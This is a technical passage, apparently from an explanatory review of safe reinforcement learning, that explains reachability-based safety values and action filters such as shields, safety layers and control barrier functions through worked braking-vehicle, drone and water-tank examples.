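An expected-cost limit applies to the expected sum of costs, whereas V takes their maximum. Ten violations of size 0.1 have the same undiscounted sum as one violation of size 1, but their maximum is only 0.1. Time spent far from the wall cannot offset a crash, because it doesn't affect the maximum. The designer also doesn't have to choose a limit d, since the boundary is always at zero.

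Once V is known, the agent can respect the limit at every future step by checking only its next action. If it starts in the feasible set and chooses only actions that lead to states with V ≤ 0, it never leaves the set. At a speed of 3, the vehicle must brake when it is 3, 4 or 5 metres from the wall, but at 6 metres it can also keep its speed. More generally, Yu and colleagues point out that the agent needs the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible set and can pursue reward elsewhere in the set.

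### Learning the safety value

Control theorists call this kind of calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. The standard numerical methods store V on a grid, so they cannot handle states made up of many numbers. The linear program for expected costs has the same limitation. In *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) described the existing tools as impractical beyond small problems and used reinforcement learning to approximate the solutions.

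Reinforcement learning algorithms usually estimate values by temporal-difference learning. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the current state partway towards a target calculated from the next state. This works reliably when the update is a contraction, meaning that each full round of updates shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor.

The equation for V doesn't have this property. If the vehicle is parked 5 metres from the wall, the next state is the same as the current one, so the equation becomes V = max{−5, V}. The correct value is −5, but 3 also satisfies the equation. A learner that started with an estimate of 3 would never correct it.

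Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min_a V(s′)}

For the parked vehicle, −5 is now the only solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on the safety of humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The discounted value approaches the original value as γ approaches 1.

Learning slows as γ approaches 1. If each round is guaranteed only to multiply the largest error by at most γ, making that error a hundred times smaller takes up to about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes another discounted formula with a tighter contraction, which lets the learner converge faster.

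### How discounting can hide a crash

The discounted value can have the wrong sign. After a crash, the vehicle's value is 1. At d = 0 and v = 2, where the crash is one step away, the value is γ. At d = 2 and v = 3 it is

V = (1 − γ)(−2) + γ × γ = γ² + 2γ − 2

When γ is below √3 − 1, or about 0.73, this expression is negative and the formula classifies the unrecoverable state as safe. At γ = 0.7, for example, the value is −0.11. Discounting in effect makes the crash less than certain, so the two metres of clearance outweigh it.

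γ must be higher at higher speeds. At d = 44 and v = 10, the vehicle is 1 metre short of its stopping distance and will crash nine steps later. The discounted value is still −0.62 at γ = 0.99 and becomes positive only when γ exceeds about 0.994. A discount factor commonly used for rewards can therefore be too low to identify unrecoverable states.

These errors are all dangerous, because they classify unrecoverable states as safe. At each update, the discounted formula gives at most the larger of h(s) and the best next value, so its exact solution never exceeds the true V and never classifies a feasible state as unsafe.

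The scale of h also affects which values of γ give the right sign. If a crash had h = 10 instead of 1, any γ above about 0.36 would give the right sign at d = 2 and v = 3. If h took only the values −1 and 1, a state k steps from an unavoidable violation would have a value of 2γ^k − 1. With γ = 0.99, this value is positive for k up to 68.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves that its discounted update for driving converges to a single solution. This makes learning well behaved, but the braking example shows that the boundary it gives can still be in the wrong place. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses other discounted value functions, which are meant to preserve the meaning of reachability and lead to different learning updates.

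### Earning reward inside the feasible set

A policy that always minimises V is as safe as possible, but it ignores the task. The braking vehicle would stop immediately even if the wall were a kilometre away. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier reachability-based learning methods for producing only such policies.

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) gives the agent different goals inside and outside the feasible set. If an episode starts in a feasible state, the agent maximises its return subject to V_π(s) ≤ 0, where V_π is the worst value of h under the agent's own policy. If it starts in an infeasible state, the agent ignores reward and minimises V_π.

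The algorithm does not know the feasible set in advance, so it uses a Lagrange multiplier λ(s) that depends on the state. It minimises

E[−return + λ(s)V_π(s)]

over policies while raising λ(s) wherever V_π(s) is positive. In a feasible state, λ(s) can settle once the policy is safe. In an infeasible state, V_π(s) never reaches zero, so λ(s) keeps rising until it hits a cap. The safety term then outweighs the reward, as intended. One network estimates λ for all states.

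Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in a finite, deterministic problem. The proof uses the same ordering of learning speeds as RCPO, with the multiplier changing slowest. If the starting states cover the whole feasible set, any policy that meets the constraint can stay safe from every feasible state.

One test of the boundary learned by RCRL used a system that resembles the braking vehicle in continuous time. Its position and speed must stay between −5 and 5, and its acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. Braking as hard as possible from speed v takes a distance of v², so from position 1 the system cannot stop before the upper limit if it is moving towards it faster than 2. The learned boundary closely matched a numerical solution. A method based on a control barrier function, a hand-designed measure of safety, found a smaller feasible set.

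A larger feasible set helped in a drone task. The drone had to follow a circle while staying between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside that band. RCRL learned to follow the circle accurately inside the band without violations. The barrier-function method also avoided violations, but its drone only moved horizontally because the method classified climbing and descending as unsafe. A Lagrangian method for expected costs earned more reward but violated the altitude limits. All results were averages over five runs.

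RCRL does not keep the agent safe while it learns. Yu and colleagues report that the agent commits more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

### When outcomes are random

With random dynamics, one action can lead to several next states. A per-step limit that must hold with probability one requires all of them to be safe:

V(s) = max{h(s), min_a max_{s′} V(s′)}

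The inner maximum is taken over every possible next state, just as minimal budgets had to cover every possible outcome. An ordinary learner averages over next states instead. If an action leads to a state with V = −10 nine times out of ten and to a crash with V = 1 otherwise, the average is −8.9, so the action looks safe.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the worst case as a game between a controller that acts to keep the system safe and a disturbance that acts to make it unsafe. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) also requires the agent to reach a target, and it includes a state only if some policy can reach the target safely under the worst disturbances. Both papers use discounting to make the values learnable.

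Planning for the worst case shrinks the feasible set. Suppose the vehicle's brakes can fail for at most one step, leaving its speed unchanged. A failure on the first step is the worst case, and the vehicle then needs v(v + 1)/2 metres to stop. At a speed of 3, it needs 6 metres instead of 3.

If the brakes can fail at every step, however rarely, they can also fail a hundred times in a row. If safety must hold with probability one, no moving vehicle then qualifies, and the feasible set contains only parked vehicles. If gusts can also push a parked vehicle by a normally distributed amount, the feasible set is empty. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a gust could push the vehicle into the wall from any distance, even if the chance is tiny.

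Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the yes-or-no question with φ(s), the probability that at least one violation occurs from state s onward. This probability is 1 if s is already a violation, and otherwise the average of φ over the possible next states.

Suppose each attempt to brake has a 10% chance of failing. If the vehicle starts at a speed of 3 and brakes at every step, its chance of crashing is 27% from 3 metres away from the wall and about 4% from 6 metres. Both states are outside the probability-one feasible set, but the crash probabilities show that starting at 6 metres is much safer.

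### Getting back to safety

Outside the feasible set, an agent that minimises only the worst violation, V, can have no incentive to return to safety. For example, a drone that starts 2 metres above its permitted altitude has a worst violation of 2 metres whether it returns immediately or stays there forever. Ganai and colleagues criticise RCRL for this and add that V gives a weak training signal, because improvements that leave the worst violation unchanged do not affect it.

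Their method, RESPO, uses the discounted sum of costs instead. The sum falls when the drone returns sooner. Inside the feasible set, RESPO requires this sum to be zero, which rules out any violation. If p(s) is the estimated probability of a violation under the safest policy, RESPO maximises

(1 − p) × (return − λ × cost) − p × cost

When p is near 0, the agent seeks reward under a zero-cost constraint, and when p is near 1, it only reduces cost. Ganai and colleagues prove that, with deterministic dynamics and a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy returns the agent to the feasible set whenever possible.

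The estimate p must have a lower learning rate than the policy but a higher one than the multiplier λ. If the rate is too high, p measures the risk under the current policy rather than the safest one. If it is too low, λ can become very large before p is accurate. Ganai and colleagues found that the reward fell when they changed p's learning rate in either direction. Training also discounts future violations, so p again understates distant dangers. With γ = 0.99, a violation certain to happen in 69 steps gives p = 0.5.

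In tests on simulated robots, RESPO usually earned the most reward among the safety methods while keeping costs low. It had no violations on a running task. On a button-pressing task with moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues gave RCRL the estimate p but kept RCRL's maximum, it still incurred high costs. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

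One test of RESPO combined hard and soft limits. Two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The hard limits were that they must not touch the walls or come within 0.5 metres of each other. The soft limit was that they should stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. RESPO kept both drones away from the walls throughout and mostly kept them far enough apart. The drones broke the soft limit midway through the task, when one had to wait while the other went through.

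### Finding the boundary from recorded data

A learner with only recorded data cannot test whether an untried action is safe. FISOR, the offline method of Zheng and colleagues, therefore estimates V from the recorded actions alone. Because a state is feasible if even one action keeps it safe, FISOR uses an expectile rather than a plain average. An expectile is a kind of weighted average, and FISOR's gives nine times as much weight to errors where an action's safety value is below the estimate.

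For example, suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a safety value of −1 and the other half have a value of 3. The ordinary average is 1, which would classify the state as infeasible. The expectile is −0.6, fairly close to the minimum of −1.

FISOR learns these feasibility values first, then the reward values, and finally the policy. This order is possible because the largest feasible set depends on the dynamics and on h, not on the policy being learned. The policy is trained to imitate recorded actions, which are weighted differently depending on the state. In feasible states, safe actions with high reward get more weight. In infeasible states, actions with smaller future violations get more weight.

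The data still has to contain some violations, and it often doesn't. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who stop a robot just before a collision. The last recorded state breaks no rule, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. An offline learner trained only on such data may treat every state in it as safe.

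The PROCO method trains several models of the dynamics on the data and uses them to simulate what could have happened next. For each simulated action, it takes the worst safety value among the models' predictions. A large language model writes the cost function from a description of the constraint, with instructions to count states close to a violation as unsafe. The dynamics models then need to predict fewer steps before reaching a state that counts as unsafe, so their errors build up less.

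Xue and colleagues prove that this procedure gives every infeasible state a positive value, but only if γ is large enough, every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and the true next state is always among the models' predictions. They acknowledge that the last condition rarely holds in practice and derive a weaker bound without it.

### Choosing between separate safe actions

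The safe actions in a state can form separate groups. If an obstacle is straight ahead, a drone may be able to pass it on the left or the right. A Gaussian policy has only one average action, so if its distribution covers both routes, that average points at the obstacle.

A diffusion policy avoids this by starting from random noise and refining it into an action over several steps, so different starting noise can lead to the left or the right route. FISOR uses such a policy offline, and Safe Score Matching (SSM), from Li and colleagues, trains one while the agent collects new data.

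SSM uses two estimates for each action. Q_r(s, a) is the future reward after action a, and Q_h(s, a) is the worst future value of h. The probability that the policy should give to an action is proportional to

- exp(αQ_r(s, a)) if V(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero for the other actions in that state
- exp(−βQ_h(s, a)) if V(s) > 0

The positive constants α and β control how strongly the policy favours the best actions. Suppose α = 1 and the drone is in a feasible state. Going left has Q_r = 2, going right has Q_r = 1, and going straight has Q_r = 4 but Q_h = 3. The drone should never go straight, even though that has the highest Q_r. It should go left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27.

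In an infeasible state, the algorithm ignores reward and favors actions with lower Q_h. If one action has Q_h = 1 and another has Q_h = 2, then with β = 5 the drone should choose the first with probability 0.993. This recovery rule does not guarantee a return to safety. It is also based on the worst violation, so it shares the weakness that Ganai and colleagues found in RCRL.

Real actions are continuous, so SSM trains its network to adjust an action to raise Q_r or lower Q_h. V(s) is the minimum of Q_h over all actions, but SSM estimates it from only eight: one action from the policy and seven slightly altered copies. This limited set may leave out the safest action, so for a given Q_h the estimate of V(s) can be too high but never too low, which makes it cautious.

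### How well Safe Score Matching works

Li and colleagues tested SSM on three flight tasks. In Quad2D, a drone follows a circle inside a narrow altitude band. In Quad3D, a drone moves to a target without hitting the ground or leaving its workspace. In the third task, a simulated F16 has to settle at low altitude within its flight limits.

SSM had the lowest tracking error on Quad2D, the lowest final error on Quad3D and the highest rate of successful stabilisation on the F16. Li and colleagues also tested each method's safety estimates by measuring how often its policy led to a violation from starting states it had classified as safe. SSM had the lowest violation rate on Quad3D and the F16. On Quad2D, RESPO had a lower rate than SSM and also classified more starting states as safe. CAL, a Lagrangian method for expected costs, classified the most unsafe starting states as safe on all three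 tasks.

In a separate test of 500 Quad3D episodes, SSM with eight candidate actions had a final error of 0.321 and violations in 2.2% of episodes. With 32 candidates, the error rose to 0.454 and no violations occurred, though zero violations in 500 episodes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. With other sizes of alteration, the violation rate rose and fell irregularly as the number of candidates increased.

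In two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a speed limit, the cost is the number of steps in a 1,000-step episode on which the agent exceeds the limit. The table gives average reward and then average cost over five training runs. RAC is a version of RCRL, and ALGD is an expected-cost method with a diffusion policy.

| Method | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| SSM | 45 / 0.5 | 2,754 / 0.0 |
| RESPO | 37 / 8.4 | 2,323 / 8.4 |
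| RAC | 75 / 14.5 | 5,014 / 391.7 |
| ALGD | 49 / 6.5 | 2,695 / 42.0 |
| CAL | 31 / 27.9 | 2,631 / 28.3 |

SSM had by far the lowest costs, with competitive rewards. RESPO trained for 10 million steps and the others for 1 million. RAC's high average on HalfCheetah comes from two runs in which the multiplier fell to about zero and the policy then broke the speed limit at almost every step. The hard constraint in RAC's formulation therefore did not prevent training from failing completely in those runs. This may be partly because Li and colleagues had adapted RAC to a shorter training period than its original settings were designed for.

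The diffusion policy may explain much of SSM's advantage on some tasks. On a car navigation task with a fixed layout, Li and colleagues also tested two Lagrangian methods with an expected-cost limit of zero:

| Method | Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average action plus noise | 29.0 | 5.67 |
| QSM-Lagrangian | Diffusion | 36.3 | 1.27 |
| SSM | Diffusion | 36.1 | 1.00 |

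Most of the improvement came with the change of policy type. The change from an expected-cost limit to a reachability constraint came with a much smaller improvement. About 93.5% of SSM's episodes had no violation. Since the average cost was 1, the remaining episodes must have averaged about 15 violations.

### Errors in the learned boundary

The proofs for SSM describe the best update for given estimates of reward and safety, but during training the agent has to learn those estimates from changing data. Li and colleagues show that if the learned Q_h is always within a known error ε of the true value, the agent can require the learned value to be at most −ε instead of at most zero, and it will never classify an infeasible state as feasible.

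For the braking vehicle, suppose ε = 1.2. The unrecoverable state at d = 2 and v = 3 has a true value of 1, so its learned value could be −0.2, which would pass a threshold of zero. A threshold of −1.2 excludes it. But this stricter threshold can also exclude a vehicle that can stop 2 metres short of the wall, since its learned value could be as high as −0.8.

Li and colleagues kept the threshold at zero in their experiments, and they say it is hard to know in general when an error bound holds. Their analysis also assumes deterministic dynamics. Zhao and colleagues raise the same problem for methods that use a learned safety estimate to correct actions. These methods can reach zero violations in tests, but a formal guarantee would require a perfect estimate, and it is hard to prove that an estimate is perfect.

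## How are unsafe actions blocked before they are taken?

At every step, an action filter checks the policy's proposed action against a model of what could happen next, then sends the machine either that action or a safe alternative. The filter can enforce a per-step limit from the first step of training, however poor the policy still is, if the model covers everything that can really happen. Otherwise, the filter can approve a dangerous action.

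*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts these methods by how they deal with unsafe actions. Suppose a robot's steering command can be anything from −1 to 1, an obstacle makes every command above 0.4 unsafe, and the policy would otherwise choose 0.9. Replacement executes some other safe action, such as a random command between −1 and 0.4 or a fixed emergency manoeuvre. Projection executes the closest safe command, which is 0.4. Masking limits the policy to commands up to 0.4 before it chooses.

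All three depend on the same check, which may reject a safe action that it cannot verify but must never approve an unsafe one. An approved action must also lead to a state that has a verified action, so an agent that starts in such a state never runs out of safe actions.

### Shields computed from a finite model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a filter, called a shield, from a logical rule and a simplified model with finitely many states. In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must not overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

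The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and the level can rise by 2 litres each second if the inflow is at its maximum and nobody draws water. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres. A filter that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, since the level can rise only to 96 in that time, but two seconds later it could reach 100 and break the rule. A one-step check fails for the braking vehicle in the same way.

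To find these thresholds, an algorithm computes the feasible set for the worst flows the model allows. Each state combines the water level, the valve's position and the time since the valve last changed. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in the feasible set under any flow the model allows. The calculation covered 602 states and took less than a second.

If the real tank always behaves as the model allows, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is no stricter than necessary. For every action it forbids, there is some environment that fits the model in which a violation could later occur whatever the agent did next.

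The guarantee does not hold where the model is wrong. If the pump could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The calculation also treats any state reached through behaviour outside the model as safe, so the shield then permits every action, even though caution might be most useful at that point.

Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so the method suits small models. But the model needs to include only what matters for the rule. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had collected. The submarine never broke the rules about when to surface, and its game performance did not change. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed,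 while a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training.

### Correcting an action with a formula

Steering commands and motor forces are continuous, so a filter cannot check them one by one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a final "safety layer" to the policy network. For each constraint, a small neural network learns from recorded steps how the action affects the constraint function h one step later. The model is

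h(s′) ≈ h(s) + g(s)·a

Here a is the action, written as a list of numbers, and g(s) gives the effect of each number on h. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The layer looks for the action closest to the proposal that keeps the predicted h at or below zero. If only one constraint requires a correction at a time, the answer is a formula:

k = max(0, (h(s) + g(s)·a) / (g(s)·g(s))) and a_safe = a − k g(s)

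Suppose a data centre is 1 degree below its temperature limit, so h = −1. The action has two parts, the computing load and the temperature of the cooling water. One unit of load raises the data centre's temperature by 2 degrees and one unit of water temperature raises it by 1 degree, so g = (2, 1). The policy proposes a = (1, 0.5), which would raise the temperature by 2.5 degrees and exceed the limit by 1.5. Then k = 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the corrected action is (1 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.3) = (0.4, 0.2), which raises the temperature by exactly 1 degree.

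The formula can fail when two limits matter at once. Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from each of two walls that meet in a corner, and the policy proposes moving 1 metre towards each. The formula corrects for only one wall, so the robot still goes 0.5 metres too far towards the other. Dalal and colleagues didn't see this problem near corners in their tests. They suggest modelling two constraints jointly, for example by using the distance to the nearer wall.

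The layer checks only the next step and has no feasible set. Dalal and colleagues rely on actions having short-term effects and on a safety margin. In a task where a spaceship flies down a corridor of width 1, corrections begin 0.05 from each wall. A fixed margin protects the ship only up to a certain speed, because the stopping distance under constant braking grows with the square of the speed. The formula also leaves out limits on the action, so it can return more braking than the engines can deliver.

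With the safety layer, the agent never violated a constraint in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. Dalal and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for coming close to the boundary, but all six margins they tested led to violations in a significant share of episodes. On both spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

The count of zero violations excludes data collection. For each task, the layer first trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, some of which could end with the agent crossing a limit. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted h more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well because the actions were less varied.

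### Slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function limits how quickly the agent may approach the boundary. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use the condition

h(s′) ≤ (1 − η)h(s), with η between 0 and 1

If a car has 10 metres to spare, h is −10. With η = 0.2, h may rise to at most −8 at the next step, then −6.4, approaching zero without crossing it. At η = 0, the car may never get closer to the boundary. At η = 1, the condition is h(s′) ≤ 0, the same as a one-step check.

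The condition protects the agent only if every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies it. Using distance alone as h usually fails this test, because a fast car may be unable to slow down enough. For the braking vehicle, h can instead be the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. Braking never increases this number, so the vehicle can always meet the condition once h is at or below zero. A valid barrier function therefore includes information about the feasible set.

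At each step, the filter looks for the smallest correction u to the proposed action a:

minimise ‖u‖ + Kε, subject to ĥ(s′) + m ≤ (1 − η)h(s) + ε, with a + u within the machine's limits

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the correction, ĥ(s′) is the predicted value of h after the corrected action, and m is a margin for model error. Cheng and colleagues start from a rough model of the machine and estimate the missing part with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of its estimates. If the car's proposed acceleration is predicted to bring h to −7.8 and the margin is 0.3, the filter adds the two to get −7.5, then reduces the acceleration until the sum is −8.

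The slack ε ensures that the calculation always returns an action. A very large K, such as 10¹², keeps ε at zero whenever the machine can satisfy the condition. Otherwise, the machine takes the action that breaks the condition least. If ε never exceeds 0.1 and η is 0.2, h can drift up to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, where the permitted increase equals the required decrease, so the method limits the size of the violation but doesn't rule it out.

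In one test, the agent had to balance a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright, while the filter's model had the pendulum's mass and length wrong by 40%. The pendulum never left the safe range with the filter, but it often did when the same learning algorithms ran without it. Another test combined a soft and a hard limit. The agent drove the fourth car in a line of five and lost reward when a gap fell to 3 metres or less, while the filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres. No gap fell below 2 metres with the filter, even though one of the two algorithms never learned to drive well. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training.

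These results require a valid h at the start. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make it even harder.

### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter approves an action only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards. A driver might follow the same rule by accelerating only while the car could still brake to a standstill on the clear road ahead. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter does the following at each step:

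1. It searches for a plan of N actions that respects every limit and ends in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The first action should be as close as possible to the policy's proposal.
2. If a plan exists, the machine executes its first action.
3. If no plan exists, the filter searches for a plan one step shorter. With an exact model, the rest of the previous plan always qualifies.
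4. If the search keeps failing, the plans keep getting shorter until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

The designer doesn't have to compute the feasible set in advance, because each successful search proves that one state belongs to it. But searching requires more computation at every step, and a short horizon can make the filter too restrictive. With N = 5 and standstill as the terminal set, the braking vehicle could not hold a speed above 4 metres per step, even a kilometre from the wall.

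Model errors build up along a plan, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for later steps. At planned step i, each limit shrinks by the fraction

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ)

The number ε sets the first reduction, and ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how quickly feedback can correct a deviation from the plan. With the paper's values of ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the reduction is 2% at the first planned step, 20% at the tenth and 38% at the twentieth. A limit of 185 degrees becomes about 181 at the first step and 149 at the tenth.

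The system provably respects all limits at all times with at least a chosen probability, if the model error is small enough and a plan exists at the start. The error bound must hold with that probability across all steps together, not just at each step.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The terminal set was a small region around the hanging position, so every plan let the pendulum fall back down safely. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the upright position without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. However, they chose ε and ρ by running simulations, which is weaker support than a proof that the actual model error was small enough.

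The later paper *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) warns that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. It adds a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and gradually brings the system back to states where the original filter works. The soft limits are used for recovery, while the hard limits still define where the system should be.

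### What the designer has to supply

The four filters need different information before they can work:

| Filter | Needed beforehand | Guarantee if this is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | A logical rule and a finite model that covers every possible outcome | No violations |
| Safety layer | Records of varied actions and a safety margin | None proven |
| Barrier function | A valid h, a rough model and a bound on its error | No violations, with a stated probability |
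| Predictive filter | A model with a bound on its error, a terminal safe set and a starting state with a plan | No violations, with a stated probability |

The last two can give a guarantee with probability one if the model error has a known maximum. Krasowski and colleagues observe that such a guarantee is impossible when a filter relies on a Gaussian process alone, because the true error can fall outside the estimated range. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses the related case of a neural network model.

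The rule itself can also be weaker than it sounds. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable violations caused by others. A car that has stopped correctly then counts as safe even if another driver hits it. In traffic, this is often the only guarantee available.

### What the agent learns from a corrected action

When the filter changes an action, the designer has to decide what the learning algorithm records. In the steering example, the policy proposes 0.9 and the robot executes 0.4. Suppose the robot then earns a reward of 5, and the designer may subtract a penalty of 2 for the correction. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

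| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.9 | 5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.9 | 3 |
| Executed action | 0.4 | 5 |
| Both | 0.9 and 0.4 | 3 and 5 |

Recording the executed action, 0.4, correctly identifies which action earned the reward. But algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, and it did not choose 0.4. Algorithms that learn from stored past experience, such as Soft Actor-Critic, can use these records more easily.

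Recording the proposed action avoids this mismatch, but the agent can't learn from the reward where the boundary is. With projection, every proposal between 0.4 and 1 leads to the same movement and the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.9 unless it is penalized for corrections.

The same indifference explains why a policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it. Suppose a filter makes the delivery robot drive around the crowd whenever it proposes to cut through. Proposing either route then earns 6, and the policy may end up proposing the shortcut every time. If an engineer removes the filter after training, the robot drives into the crowd. A penalty makes this less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on. Masking has a similar problem, because the agent never tries the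 masked actions and so never learns their consequences.

To guide the policy, Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network to learn the sum of the filter's earlier corrections and add it to the policy's next proposal. If the policy proposes 0.9 and the learned correction is −0.5, the filter receives 0.4 and doesn't need to change it. In the example run of the pendulum test with the final policy, the filter made no corrections. It still checked every action, because the learned correction doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

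A filter also changes which actions the agent explores. If 30% of the policy's proposed actions are unsafe and projection maps them all to the same boundary point, the agent executes that action 30% of the time. Random replacement instead spreads those trials evenly over the safe actions.

Some filters' decisions depend on past events, and the agent may need that information too. For example, the water-tank shield treats a valve that opened one second ago differently from one that opened three seconds ago. If the agent observes the states of both the tank and the shield, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that standard learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees when a shield is in place.

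### Masking, replacement and projection in tests

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balanced a pendulum described by its angle and speed. In the other, it stabilised a drone that was described by six numbers and moved in a vertical plane under bounded random disturbances. All methods used the same set of verified states. The comparison covered five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each.

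The filtered agents had no violations, while the unfiltered agents still had some after training converged. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking when the agents recorded their proposed actions. Replacement also needed fewer interventions, though Krasowski and colleagues measured interventions differently for masking.

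Adding a penalty for corrections gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. These agents outperformed the average unfiltered agent, so the filter did not reduce reward in this test. Recording the executed action seemed to help only with projection and reduced performance with replacement.

Penalizing the agent for corrected actions does not always help. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot in a 15-by-9 grid with another moving robot. The agent could rank several actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest route. One possible reason is that this route passed close to danger, where exploratory moves often triggered corrections, so the penalties pushed the agent away from it.

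Masking may also have done poorly because of the version tested. Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a method for continuous actions, which rescales the full range of commands to fit a safe range with the same centre. In the steering example, commands from −1 to 0.4 are safe, but a range centred on zero can only extend from −0.4 to 0.4, so the agent loses the safe commands between −1 and −0.4. Results from other studies in their survey are mixed. One driving study found that masking learned slightly faster than projection, while another found that it reached the goal less often, perhaps because its agent had only three actions to choose from.

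Both test systems were small, and the method used to check actions requires too much computation for systems with many state variables. Krasowski and colleagues still expect the results to carry over to real machines, because engineers often use a simple model and treat everything it leaves out as a bounded disturbance. Engineers would have to check that the bound covers the behaviour recorded on the real machine. Some surveyed methods have run on physical hardware, including robot arms and a small F1TENTH race car.

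## Can violations be avoided while the agent is still learning?

A filter can block unsafe actions from the first step of training because the designer gives it a model. Without a model or some other prior knowledge, no agent is guaranteed to avoid violations while it learns.

If an agent in a CMDP knows neither the costs nor the transitions, it cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Suppose a robot must leave an unfamiliar building by one of two doors that look the same. One leads outside and the other opens onto a lift shaft. The robot has no evidence about which is which, so its first choice cannot depend on where the shaft is. In at least one of the two possible arrangements, it has at least a 50% chance of falling.

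If there is a third door that the robot knows is safe, it can use that door forever and never fall, but it learns nothing about the other two. If one of them is a shortcut, the robot loses the same amount of reward in every episode. To do better without risk, it needs some way to infer from the actions it has tried whether untried ones are safe.

A bound on how quickly the cost can change provides one such connection. Suppose the cost can change by at most 0.5 for each metre per second of speed, and the robot measures a cost of 0.2 at 1 metre per second. If the cost limit is 0.5, every speed up to 1.6 metres per second is safe. If the robot then measures a cost of 0.3 at 1.6, it can safely go up to 2. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) similarly assumes known bounds on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change, to keep every episode of learning safe.

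An expected-cost limit makes the obstacle much smaller. If the robot may fall 0.1 times per episode on average, it can use the safe door in nine episodes out of ten and an unknown door in the tenth. Even if the unknown door always leads to a fall, the expected cost is 0.1 falls per episode, which is within the limit. The robot can therefore use any unused allowance to experiment, which it cannot do under a ban on every violation because it has no allowance.

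### How to count violations during learning

Researchers usually measure learning over K episodes. Let π_k be the policy in episode k and π* the best policy that meets the limit. Regret is the reward lost compared with using π* from the start:

Regret = Σ_k [J(π*) − J(π_k)]

For an expected-cost limit d, there are two ways to add up violations:

Signed violation = Σ_k [J_c(π_k) − d]

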